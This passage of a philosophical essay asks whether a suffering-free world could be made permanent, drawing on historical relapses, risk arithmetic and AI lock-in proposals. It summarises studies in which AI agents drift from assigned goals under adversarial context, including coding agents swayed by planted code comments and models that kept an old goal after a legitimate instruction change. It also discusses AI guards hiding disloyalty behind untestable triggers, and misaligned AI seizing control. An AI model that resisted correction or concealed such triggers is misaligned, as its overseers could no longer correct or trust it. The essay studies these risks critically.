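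Eight years was too short for a new generation to replace the old one, but different people had taken power in Paris, and sugar was still profitable. The law of 1794 had removed neither the motive for slavery nor the means of enforcing it, so abolition lasted only where people could resist slavery's return.

Torture has also returned in countries that had outlawed it. France abolished judicial torture in the 1780s, but its army tortured prisoners in Algeria in the 1950s. Russia banned torture in 1801, but in 1937 Stalin's police were using it on a huge scale with official permission. The United States ratified the United Nations convention against torture in 1994, but after the attacks of September 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency waterboarded prisoners, a form of near-drowning. Government lawyers advised in 2002 that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as that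 of a serious injury such as organ failure.

The American case shows how a commitment can fail without anyone repealing it. The ban on torture remained in force, but officials redefined torture. Officials in a painless world could likewise keep the ban on suffering but classify a mild dread of failure as "motivation" rather than suffering.

In all these cases, the people who restored the practice expected others to bear it. Bonaparte, for example, ran no risk of being enslaved himself. A painless world would face the same danger from anyone who wanted to make others suffer.

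A painless world's biology would give it some protection that the French law abolishing slavery in 1794 didn't provide. Bonaparte needed only a new law and enough soldiers to restore slavery, because people's bodies were as easy to exploit as before. If the government of a painless world legalised suffering, people there would still be unable to suffer until someone altered their bodies or bred a new generation that could. Opponents might have years to stop it. But the delay wouldn't protect a new animal or person designed to suffer from the start.

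The people of Guadeloupe also knew what they were fighting against. Citizens of a painless world would know suffering only from books and might resist its return less fiercely.

These examples can make reversal look more common than it is, because they were chosen as cases that went wrong. Britain passed a law in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its empire and has never brought slavery back.

### Smallpox

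Smallpox is a better comparison for a change that is biological as well as legal. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, but in 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the virus in a building where researchers were studying it, and died. The World Health Organization's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold the smallpox virus. Governments have repeatedly postponed its destruction, partly because researchers want it for vaccine and drug research. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of it.

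Destroying every vial of smallpox would no longer be enough to prevent the disease from returning. In 2018, the virologist David Evans and his colleagues in Canada reported making horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The materials cost about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox is public, so a skilled team could probably make that virus too.

If suffering were abolished, tissue samples and files of old gene sequences would still offer a way to bring it back, and, as with smallpox, people would have reasons to keep them. The world has also become more vulnerable to smallpox because countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease had gone.

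Smallpox eradication is an imperfect comparison for two reasons. An escaped smallpox virus could infect a whole city within months, whereas a restored gene for pain would normally spread only as its carriers had children. But nobody profits from smallpox, so its absence for nearly fifty years is weak evidence of how long people would give up forms of suffering they could profit from.

### The arithmetic of relapse

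If the risk of relapse is r₁ in the first century, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance of lasting n centuries is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

If a commitment against suffering has a constant 0.1 per cent risk of ending each century, its chance of lasting a million years is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

A larger risk can be safer if it keeps falling. Say it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent. Added together for ever, these risks come to only

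1% / 0.1 = 10 per cent,

so the chance of never relapsing is about 90 per cent.

For permanence to be possible, the risk also has to fall fast enough that the risks for all future centuries add up to a finite number. Suppose the centuries are numbered from the first, and the risk in each is 1 per cent divided by the square root of its number. The risk would fall to 0.1 per cent by the hundredth century and 0.01 per cent by the ten-thousandth, but the chance of the commitment lasting a million years would be only 14 per cent. The chance of it lasting for ever would be zero, because the sum of the risks has no limit.

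Even a small risk would prevent that if it never went away. Suppose the risk that falls by a tenth each century can't go below 0.001 per cent, perhaps because there is always some chance of an accident or a determined sadist. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 82 per cent, but the chance of lasting a hundred million is about 0.004 per cent.

Spreading into space multiplies the risks. If a million independent settlements each have a one-in-a-million risk of relapse, the chance that at least one relapses is

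1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

To bring this down to 1 per cent, each settlement would need a risk of about one in 100 million. If the settlements all shared one culture or one kind of AI guard, their risks wouldn't be independent. A relapse somewhere would then be less likely, but it could happen everywhere at once.

These calculations stop at the first relapse, although a society can recover from one, as France did in 1848. If the risk of relapse were 0.1 per cent a century and each relapse had a 50 per cent chance of ending each century, the world would be free of suffering 99.8 per cent of the time in the long run. For anyone who cares about the total amount of suffering, recovering quickly may matter more than never relapsing. But a relapse might never end if it coincided with a government that wanted lock-in. Karnofsky observes that societies without lock-in keep getting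 new chances to adopt it, whereas even a few years under a government that wants it could make it indefinite.

No historical record could confirm risks as low as these. To be 95 per cent confident that a risk is below 0.1 per cent a century, an observer would need about 3,000 centuries without a relapse. Observing many societies at once would help only if they were independent of one another. A claim that abolition would last a million years must therefore rest on understanding what causes and prevents relapses.

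### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers can observe drift in hours instead of centuries by studying AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four language models an imaginary investment fund to manage. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal, without ordering it to switch.

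An agent's drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that it devoted to its assigned goal, compared with when nobody put pressure on it. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, gave a score of 0.2. When the goal was stated simply, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents emphatically to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words), but all four agents drifted to some extent.

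Newer models drift less, but they can inherit drift from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models or variants, and none showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 rounds of trading. But when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. In a harder version, the older model had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money correctly, but didn't sell the shares they should no longer have held.

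This resembles the succession of human leaders. If an AI guard had begun to make exceptions, its successor might allow no new ones but leave the old ones in place. The problem depends on the task, though. Most of the agents recovered well when they had to decide the order in which hospital patients were seen.

An AI that resists changes to its goals might protect a commitment against suffering from a saboteur, but it might also ignore a legitimate correction. When Menon and colleagues replaced the original instructions with the opposite goal halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

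Agents can also drift more easily in one direction than the other. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow, then put comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke a rule to put security before efficiency, but by the ninth task it was breaking the opposite rule every time. Another agent, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy instead.

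An agent that had learned to care strongly about preventing suffering might therefore be hard to turn directly against that goal. But someone could exploit the goal, for instance by claiming that the agent must release the old pain genes to save patients' lives. Saebo and colleagues warn that attackers could similarly manipulate coding agents by inventing security concerns.

The drift in these experiments came from the text in the models' context, not from changes to the models themselves, so a fresh copy without that text would start again with its original goal. The results are better evidence of how an agent behaves during one long assignment than of what its successors will value in a thousand years.

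*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among AI agents, argues that what matters is whether a population keeps behaving well as its members change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,200 simulated people, played by language models, values taken from an international survey and had them debate subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Over about 4,000 conversations, only 2 to 7 per cent drifted substantially from their starting values. But more than half had never expressed the values they were given, and moderate views tended to collapse towards one end of the scale. Because the people were simulated, these percentages can't be used to predict how a human society would change. But the results suggest that a society handing its commitment against suffering to AI agents should first check that the agents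 have adopted it, because a system that never held the commitment could still look stable.

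## Using AI to make a suffering-free order permanent

AI systems that had really adopted a commitment against suffering might keep it far longer than any human society could. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for such permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve complicated values exactly, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

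### How lock-in would work

A written constitution doesn't cover questions its authors never considered, but a stored mind might be able to answer them. An institution could preserve a digital copy of a founder's brain, if such copies become possible, or an AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders. Computers can copy either one exactly and repair random errors by comparing the copies.

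Human officials have their own ambitions, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have AI systems carry out the stored values instead, after testing the systems in many simulated situations and examining their internal workings. When a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original judge, unchanged by later events. It might start several copies, give each the details of the case in a different order, and have them debate. Other AI systems would supervise any that had been working and learning for a long time.

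Finally, the argument assumes that the institution has military and economic power no rival can challenge, and that it wants to keep this power. It could then store spare copies of everything it needs at sites around the world, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy it. Asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because their dust would block the sunlight that crops need, but nuclear-powered machines could keep running.

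William MacAskill describes a similar arrangement in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, puts it in charge of the police and army, stores copies of it in several places, and regularly reactivates the original to check the versions in use. He compares this to letting the American Supreme Court ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

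Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AGI that costs no more than human workers, but they don't assume superintelligence or that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. They are confident about storage and holding on to power, but less confident about keeping AI systems loyal. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

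They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps almost nobody would create something they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar moral conclusions after enough thought, whoever was in charge at first. They also allow that lock-in might happen without deliberate effort, since values might settle once people stopped dying of old age and had no major technologies left to invent.

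### Storing and interpreting one rule

Suppose the founders of a painless world want to lock in the rule "no mind may be made to suffer". The rule is useless without an account of what counts as a mind and what counts as suffering, so they would also have to store a theory of consciousness, the physical conditions for states below hedonic zero, and their verdicts on thousands of cases. Anyone who stole this archive could learn from it how to cause suffering.

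They might also want a judge who remembers pain, since nobody else in a painless world would. A digital copy of someone alive today could serve as that judge. But if the copy can suffer, waking it to hear a distressing case might make it suffer, which would break the rule it is there to interpret.

A thousand years later, an engineer might build a computer out of optical chips and cultured nerve cells. The judge would check whether the parts share a single quantum state if the founders had stored Pearce's theory, or what the parts do if they had stored a functionalist theory. Two judges that faithfully applied their stored theories could therefore give opposite verdicts, and starting fresh copies of either would only repeat its verdict.

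Further learning might not help. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that an AI system's goals depend on its other concepts, so it is unclear what happens to a goal if the meaning of one of those concepts shifts. If scientists came to think that "mind" was a loose name for many unrelated processes, a judge who accepted this might apply the rule to thermostats or to nothing.

When the right answer is unclear, the institution could choose one that is certainly not disastrous. Here that means banning the new computer. This caution works if people can accept losing some harmless machines and if someone notices the question in the first place.

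Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of an AI system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction. It needn't decide every borderline case as its creators would, so long as it stops the flagrant ones. A rule against suffering leaves less room for error, because the owner of one borderline mind could make a billion copies of it. Mistakes would also be harder to notice, since a system that nobody recognises as a mind could suffer indefinitely without anyone finding out, whereas people would learn of a bomb the inspectors had missed when it exploded.

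### What the guards would have to watch

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that, to stay in power, a dominant institution might need to control only very destructive weapons, unauthorised departures into space and possibly the spread of some ideas. To enforce a ban on suffering, it would also have to monitor embryos, laboratories, wild animals and every computer powerful enough to run a mind. A technician who bred one mouse that felt pain would break the ban, even though he would be no threat to a world government.

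Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could watch everyone by assigning an AI guard to each person, though they doubt that stability would need so much surveillance. They roughly estimate that in 2022 it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, a constant guard for each of ten billion people would have cost about 876 trillion dollars a year, more than eight times the world's total output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall below 1 per cent of that output. At past rates of progress, which they put at 6-fold to 300-fold a decade, this would take about 12 to 39 years. So the surveillance would probably become affordable.

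The AI systems guarding the order might themselves be sentient. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that resetting and testing them would then raise severe ethical problems, and they hope that designers could build some systems that these procedures wouldn't harm. Their tests include simulated emergencies. If a guard could feel dread, testing its loyalty with a thousand realistic crises would cause the kind of suffering it was built to prevent. The founders would therefore need to establish reliably whether the guards could suffer before switching on the first one.

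### A hundred and one copies

Redundancy protects very well against random errors. Suppose the institution keeps 101 copies of the rule and follows whatever the majority say. Each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. A corrupt majority needs at least 51 bad copies, and the chance of that is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to 101,

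where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 101. The sum comes to about 1.2 × 10^-73, well below 1 in 10^70. If the institution replaced the bad copies every year and faced the same risk again the next, the chance of a corrupt majority at any time in a trillion years would still be below 1 in 10^60.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the original had a design flaw, such as a wrong definition of suffering. Every copy would have the same flaw, so a majority vote would preserve it.

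| Number of copies | Chance that random errors corrupt a majority | Chance of failure, including a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 101 | about 1 in 10^73 | 0.1% |

With only three copies, the shared flaw is more than three times as likely as a corrupt majority, so the other 98 copies add little protection. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point about hardware. It treats independence as a reasonable assumption for small errors, but notes that no way of storing data inside one computer would protect the data if a meteor hit the machine. A shared design flaw would likewise affect every copy at once, even if the copies ran on separate computers.

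The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two guidance computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, which couldn't handle a number larger than its programmers had expected, so they failed within a tenth of a second of each other and the rocket broke up.

The obvious remedy is to use different designs, but separate teams make similar mistakes. If three teams built separate judges, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 1 in 330,000. Similar mistakes would raise that chance. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors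 had been unrelated.

Teams working on suffering would have even more in common. They would read the same philosophers and study the same species, and in a painless world none of them would have felt pain. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all shared a mistaken assumption, the risk of error could not fall below that, however many judges they built. Shared errors therefore limit permanence far more than damaged data does. To reduce them, people have to find out what suffering is, which is much harder than making backups.

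### Keeping the guards loyal

Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goal its developers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems needn't be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and spend decades examining its own. Their values also need only be close to those of the institution's founders. This last allowance helps less when the goal is to prevent suffering, since an AI with nearly the right values is the kind that might create a hell by mistake.

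According to *AGI and Lock-in*, if developers fail to solve even the easier problem before AGI spreads, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in control than ordinary politics is to continue.

Testing can miss a disloyal system. A system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them may be beyond every tester, so no test would trigger the disloyal behaviour. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets an input of a kind nobody could have tested, and inspecting its internal workings for suspicious plans. They think such inspection will more likely than not become good enough, at least for an institution willing to choose its AI systems partly for being easy to understand.

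Loyalty would be easier to preserve if an AI system kept its values in a separate file that learning didn't change. Robin Hanson doubts that AGI will be built that way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations don't die of old age, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die of old age either, but it deteriorates as people modify it and the systems around it change.

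These examples show that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable, but they leave open whether an institution could do so if it tried. Anyone with a stored copy of a program can restore it to its original state, which nobody can do for a city. Nadaf found that suppressing malice in a language model also made it worse at writing villains. This is more direct evidence for Hanson's doubt, because the malicious disposition and the skill of portraying it were not neatly separate.

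Resetting the guards also has a drawback. A guard that returned to its original state every morning would forget what it had learned about new kinds of mind, though one that kept learning might drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. If a judge who had studied the nerve-cell computer decided that its pain didn't matter, a copy that hadn't studied it could hear a summary of the reasoning and object. But the copy might also object to a true discovery, as a doctor from 1800 might object to a summary of modern psychiatry.

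An institution that feared drift above all could stop people from doing philosophy, and even halt technological progress. Stopping both has some appeal for a rule against suffering, because without new technology there would be few new kinds of mind to judge. But a society that gave up technology before it could leave Earth would die there, since the ageing sun will make complex life impossible in perhaps one or two billion years. Stopping only philosophy would be the worst choice, because engineers would keep inventing new kinds of mind and the institution would have to judge them by an old theory.

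### Rivals

Such a dominant institution would be a singleton, and it may never exist. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove many things that have kept societies changing, including natural disasters and governments' inability to see everything that goes on. He is less sure that it would end competition between societies, but it might if the first to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack.

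Karnofsky thinks that if competition continued, the most productive and aggressive digital beings might populate most of the galaxy. A rule against suffering would then survive only if obeying it didn't put them at a disadvantage. He also imagines a world that deliberately protects diversity and unpredictability, in which nobody could guarantee that the rule would last. He calls himself "far from confident" in this reasoning.

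Hanson is more sceptical. In his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he says the book's only scenario that might let one power impose its values everywhere is a sudden leap by a single AI project. Hanson doubts this will happen. He also thinks that giving a central authority the power to limit competition is itself dangerous, because values would then stop changing much sooner.

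MacAskill thinks lock-in might not require a singleton. Two countries could sign a treaty, build all their military and police AI to enforce it, and let each other inspect the systems. For a treaty against suffering, they would also have to inspect each other's data centres and embryo clinics, which most governments would resist. The treaty also wouldn't protect minds in countries that hadn't signed it.

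He adds that a balance of power could last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, perhaps because star systems are so far apart. This would protect a painless society, but it would equally protect a cruel one. If a settler took his followers to a distant star and began torturing them, his neighbours might know and be unable to intervene. A universal ban on suffering would therefore need either a singleton that controlled every departure or weapons that could overcome any defence, and those weapons could also be used to overthrow the painless society.

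### Other civilisations

Even a singleton on Earth would have no authority over aliens. Tom Murcko raises this problem in an objection that Pearce published on HedWeb. If there are millions of intelligent species elsewhere, Murcko argues, some are almost certainly more advanced than we are and just as determined to pursue goals for the whole universe. Some may want to abolish suffering in the way Pearce does, and could do it better without us. Others may share the aim but choose different means, and Murcko thinks we should trust their judgement even if they decided to eliminate life on Earth. The rest will want something else, in which case the most advanced species will get its way and efforts to abolish suffering on Earth will have only "local and temporary" value.

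Pearce disputes the assumption that there are millions of such species. Astronomers have found no alien signals, artefacts or galaxy-sized engineering projects, and he very tentatively concludes that there are no spacefaring civilisations within a few billion light years. Others may exist beyond the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us, so they could neither help nor harm us.

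The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is better evidence about our own galaxy than about distant ones. We see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, and a civilisation could have arisen there since. If it expanded at almost the speed of light, it would reach us soon after we first saw signs of it.

Even so, a "temporary" order could last a very long time. Hanson expects competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and *AGI and Lock-in* cites a model in which the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour aliens. If Earth's descendants held their cluster of galaxies until about 150 billion years from now, outsiders could no longer reach them because of the expansion of space.

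Murcko also assumes that the most advanced species wins. But if defence is easier than attack, a less advanced civilisation could hold the space it already occupies. Abolition could then last within that space, though it would still be local.

Pearce would rather look for suffering on other planets than wait for alien visitors. He thinks self-copying robotic probes could carry the abolitionist project to other planets, though covering our galaxy alone would take millions or tens of millions of years. He expects early life anywhere to be carbon-based, and complex animals to have evolved a pleasure-pain axis as they did on Earth, so similar genetic methods might work on them.

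Helping these animals would extend abolition, but it would also give the guards more to protect, far from anyone who could correct them. A probe 50,000 light years from Earth that sent home a question would wait 100,000 years for an answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think distant settlements could stay faithful to the original values with enough error correction, and could settle any differences by a procedure agreed in advance. Error correction deals with random errors, but if the founders' theory of suffering was wrong, every probe would carry the mistake, along with the tools for redesigning whole ecosystems.

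### The same method could preserve cruelty

The method doesn't depend on the rule being good. An institution could replace "no mind may be made to suffer" with "the founder's enemies must suffer" and use the same storage, loyal judges and surveillance. *AGI and Lock-in* says that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill imagines Stalin being able, in the 1950s, to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate it closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin, and without outside interference the regime might never have ended. MacAskill expects people who become world dictators to have stronger Dark Tetrad traits than average, and so to be more likely to torture their enemies for entertainment. Their subjects might not object, because a ruler who could choose the preferences of each new generation could make sure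 people approved of him.

Moral reflection might favour kinder rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that institutions that kept doing philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started, but a cruel founder could prevent this by forbidding philosophy.

A ruler wouldn't need the whole system from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then those to secure another 40, and so on. After 17 such periods it would have lasted more than a million years. If each period had a 1 per cent chance of ending in failure, the government would have about an 84 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk were instead 1 per cent each year, it would almost certainly fail within the first thousand years.

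Abolitionists who built up their safeguards in this way would be most vulnerable at the beginning. Someone who took over in the third decade could change the stored rule and keep everything else, and the change would become harder to undo with each later period.

A cruel order also has the advantage that it can survive local failures, which a painless one cannot. Suppose either kind of order has spread to a thousand settlements, each with an independent 1 per cent chance that its guards fail. A single failure would end a universal absence of suffering, so the chance that it survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A ruler who just wants some of his enemies to suffer for ever loses only if the guards fail in every settlement, and the chance of that is 1 in 10^2000. His victims' best hope would be a design flaw shared by all the settlements, because the guards could then fail everywhere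 at once.

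## Should the absence of suffering be made irreversible?

A painless society that could preserve a rule against suffering for millions of years might still do better to keep the power to change the rule. An irreversible choice gives up what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with more knowledge. Supporters of permanence think nobody needs the option to restore suffering.

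### An option nobody should use

People have a reason to keep an option open only if they might learn something that would make it right to use. Strict negative utilitarians think that only suffering matters morally, so no discovery about art, growth or happiness could justify bringing it back. On a milder view, enough happiness can outweigh a headache, but nothing can outweigh suffering beyond a certain intensity. On either view, the option to restore extreme suffering is worthless and also dangerous, because someone might use it, so a society that can remove the option should do so.

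Pearce defended the premise to Raal with a thought experiment. A genie offers someone a vast increase in pleasure in exchange for a smaller, but still enormous, increase in another person's suffering. Pearce thinks a classical utilitarian has to accept, and he calls the prospect "morally obscene". Most people would probably refuse too, but perhaps only because somebody else would suffer. The example is a good reason not to impose suffering on others, but it doesn't show that nobody may accept suffering for themselves.

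The argument also fails to distinguish the power to restore suffering from the power to amend the rule against it. If engineers discovered after 300 years that a kind of machine exempt from the rule was in agony, the society could protect those machines only by amending the rule. Even a strict negative utilitarian should therefore want some power of amendment. The founders could allow only amendments that protect more minds, but then nobody could lift a mistaken ban on a useful, harmless machine.

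### Who suffers, and who decides

Doctors have been badly wrong about who suffers. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors thought newborns' nervous systems were too immature for them to feel much pain. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had weaker stress reactions and fewer complications, and hospitals changed their practice. If the older theory had been part of an unchangeable rule, the evidence would have made no difference. If Pearce is wrong that digital computers can't suffer, a permanent rule based on his view could have far more victims.

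Some people may also have good reasons to value a little pain. Raal suggested that minor discomforts can be useful, as when legal hurdles to divorce prevent rash decisions. Pearce agreed that people with today's biology sometimes need sanctions, but he would replace the discomfort with a painless signal. That works for divorce, because a waiting period needn't hurt, but not for a mourner who thinks her grief ought to hurt. Under a permanent rule against suffering, she couldn't feel that pain even if everyone else came to agree with her.

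Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. The founders of a permanent painless order would face the same objection from everyone born later. But a child born after suffering returned wouldn't have consented to it either, and she would have a more serious complaint than someone born unable to grieve.

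Someone might capture the machinery of prevention, and permanence would also give people a reason to fight over it. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) discusses, MacAskill argues that openly ruling out lock-in would remove "the pressure to get there first". Rivals who expect a permanent settlement may neglect safety or use force to make sure it is theirs. If abolitionists announced that their rule would become unchangeable in ten years, a state that rejected it would have until then to stop them. Ruling out lock-in would still require enforcement, because someone would have to prevent every later attempt at it.

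### Getting stuck in paradise

On HedWeb, Pearce considers the worry that humanity could get stuck in a state that is better than today's but far from the best. He replies that even a severely flawed result would be much better than what natural selection has produced. That is a good answer for anyone choosing between abolition and the present world. But a society that had already abolished suffering would be choosing whether to keep the ability to correct its remaining flaws.

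Pearce adds that people could also get stuck by relying on social reform alone, without genetic engineering. He thinks psychoactive drugs might even help them escape, much as some computer programs use random jolts to move on from a solution that is better only than similar ones. But a permanent rule against suffering would rule out many such jolts, because it would have to prevent any that might take someone below hedonic zero.

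He also expects his programme to make people livelier, arguing that enhancing the brain's dopamine function would strengthen motivation and widen the range of activities people enjoy, so they would be less likely to settle into a rut. He may be right, but curiosity also makes the historian in a painless world want to know how a burn feels. A population that seeks novelty would therefore be less likely to remain painless.

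Finally, Pearce writes that getting "generically" stuck in paradise is "precisely what some of us are after". This is his best reply, because a society could fix the lower limit of experience at zero and leave everything above it open. People could still change their art, their politics and how happy they were. But the founders would have to permanently define who has experiences and where zero lies, so they could still repeat the mistake about newborns.

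### Who would enforce it?

A critic on HedWeb sees a contradiction in promising to end suffering while forcing nobody to be happy, since some people will always choose to be miserable. Pearce answers that he advocates abolishing only involuntary suffering, and merely predicts that all suffering will end. He thinks future people will be no more likely to choose emotional pain than people today are to choose surgery without anaesthetic.

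He concedes that absolute personal freedom is "probably untenable". Parents make sick children take foul-tasting medicine, and a far more advanced civilisation might think adult humans understand their own interests no better than toddlers. Even so, he concludes that libertarians must presumably let adults keep hurting themselves.

This protects a man who wants to keep his own sadness, but it doesn't settle what should happen to his daughter. If he refuses to edit her genome, her suffering will be involuntary, and someone will have to overrule him to prevent it. Pearce doesn't explain who would overrule him, what they could do if he hid her, or who would stop a technician from breeding an animal that feels pain.

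The comparison with surgery doesn't help here. A hospital can let a patient refuse an anaesthetic because the refusal hurts nobody else. A permanent ban on suffering needs a way to stop the few people whose choices would hurt others, and predicting that they will be rare doesn't provide one.

### Lock in now or wait a century?

Suppose a newly painless society can lock in its rule immediately, with a 5 per cent chance that the rule contains a permanent flaw. A century of research would cut that chance to 1 per cent, but it would also add about a 1 per cent chance of relapse before the lock-in. If the flaw does harm F and a relapse does harm R, the expected harms are

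- locking in now: 0.05 × F
- waiting: 0.01 × F + 0.01 × R

If R is how bad a relapse would be and F is how bad the flaw would be, waiting is better when 0.01 × R is less than 0.04 × F. The society should therefore wait unless a relapse would be more than about four times as bad as the flaw.

People with different moral views will set that ratio differently, even if they agree on what would happen. Suppose the flaw would cause 1 unit of hidden suffering and prevent 9 of happiness, perhaps by banning something harmless and wonderful. A relapse would cause 20 units of suffering and destroy 10 of happiness.

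| How much suffering counts | Harm from the flaw | Harm from a relapse | Ratio | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as happiness | 10 | 30 | 3 | Wait |
| Ten times as much as happiness | 19 | 210 | about 11 | Lock in now |
| Only suffering counts | 1 | 20 | 20 | Lock in now |

The strict negative utilitarian locks in because the flaw's main harm is lost happiness, which she gives no weight. But if the flaw would cause 10 units of hidden suffering instead of 1, the three ratios fall to about 1.6, 1.9 and 2, and everyone should wait. People who care only about suffering have at least as much reason as anyone else to fear a permanent mistake about who can suffer.

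A small chance of an engineered hell can reverse the answer. Suppose 99 relapses in 100 are temporary and a tenth as bad as the flaw, but the other one leads to a permanent hell 1,000 times as bad as the flaw. The average relapse is then about ten times as bad as the flaw, so the society should lock in now.

But early lock-in could also lead to a hell if a tyrant captured the guards. If building the machinery a century early added a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same hell, the expected harm from locking in now would rise from 0.05 × F to 0.15 × F. Waiting would again be better, with an expected harm of about 0.11 × F. So the choice may depend mostly on whether a tyrant could more easily take over a society without permanent guards or the guards themselves.

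Waiting once before making the absence of suffering irreversible is not a reason to wait for ever. If a second century of research cut the chance of a flaw only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, with the same 1 per cent risk of relapse as the first, waiting again would be better only if a relapse were less than half as bad as the flaw.

Pearce's views on delay offer some support for waiting before lock-in. On HedWeb he argues that it would be reckless to postpone abolition until humanity is wiser, because so many beings are suffering now. People demand more proof of safety for a better aspirin than for a drug that might save an AIDS patient's life. But he adds that a society already free of pain would be foolish to risk its well-being on hazardous enhancements. A similar caution could apply to lock-in, which isn't an enhancement but would be an untested and irreversible intervention in a society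 with no known suffering left to relieve.

### Would an empty world be safer?

Any world with life in it carries some risk that suffering will return. If only suffering matters, a world without sentient life may therefore look like the surest way to abolish it. Philosophers use this implication against negative utilitarianism in what is known as the world-destruction argument. If someone could painlessly kill every sentient being, minimising suffering would seem to require it. Critics conclude that the theory must be wrong, because killing everyone would be monstrous. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius in 1955 and R. N. Smart in 1958. Ord (2013) also makes it in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*.

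The objection applies even to a world that has abolished suffering. In one version that Knutsson discusses, a paradise will contain some brief, mild suffering if it continues, so minimising suffering favours an empty world. For someone who minimises expected suffering, a small risk of relapse has the same effect. A supporter of permanence who counts only suffering therefore needs a reason not to prefer an empty world.

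Pearce told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, but that in practice he wants the law to enshrine the sanctity of life. He explains why in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), arguing that nobody could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life painlessly, and that even contemplating it would cause distress. Since such a plan would also fail, he concludes that a sophisticated negative utilitarian has a duty to argue against it. When he and Raal discussed destroying a blissful civilisation to prevent a single pinprick, Pearce argued that the inhabitants' fear of annihilation would be far worse than the pinprick. "Everyone should feel safe," he said, though he admitted that the reasoning needed more work.

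This reasoning holds in today's world, but like Pearce's argument against compulsion, it loses its force once nobody can feel distress. Knutsson raises a more general problem with such defences. A rule against killing that people adopt for its good effects may stop them from killing everyone, but it doesn't imply that killing everyone would be wrong.

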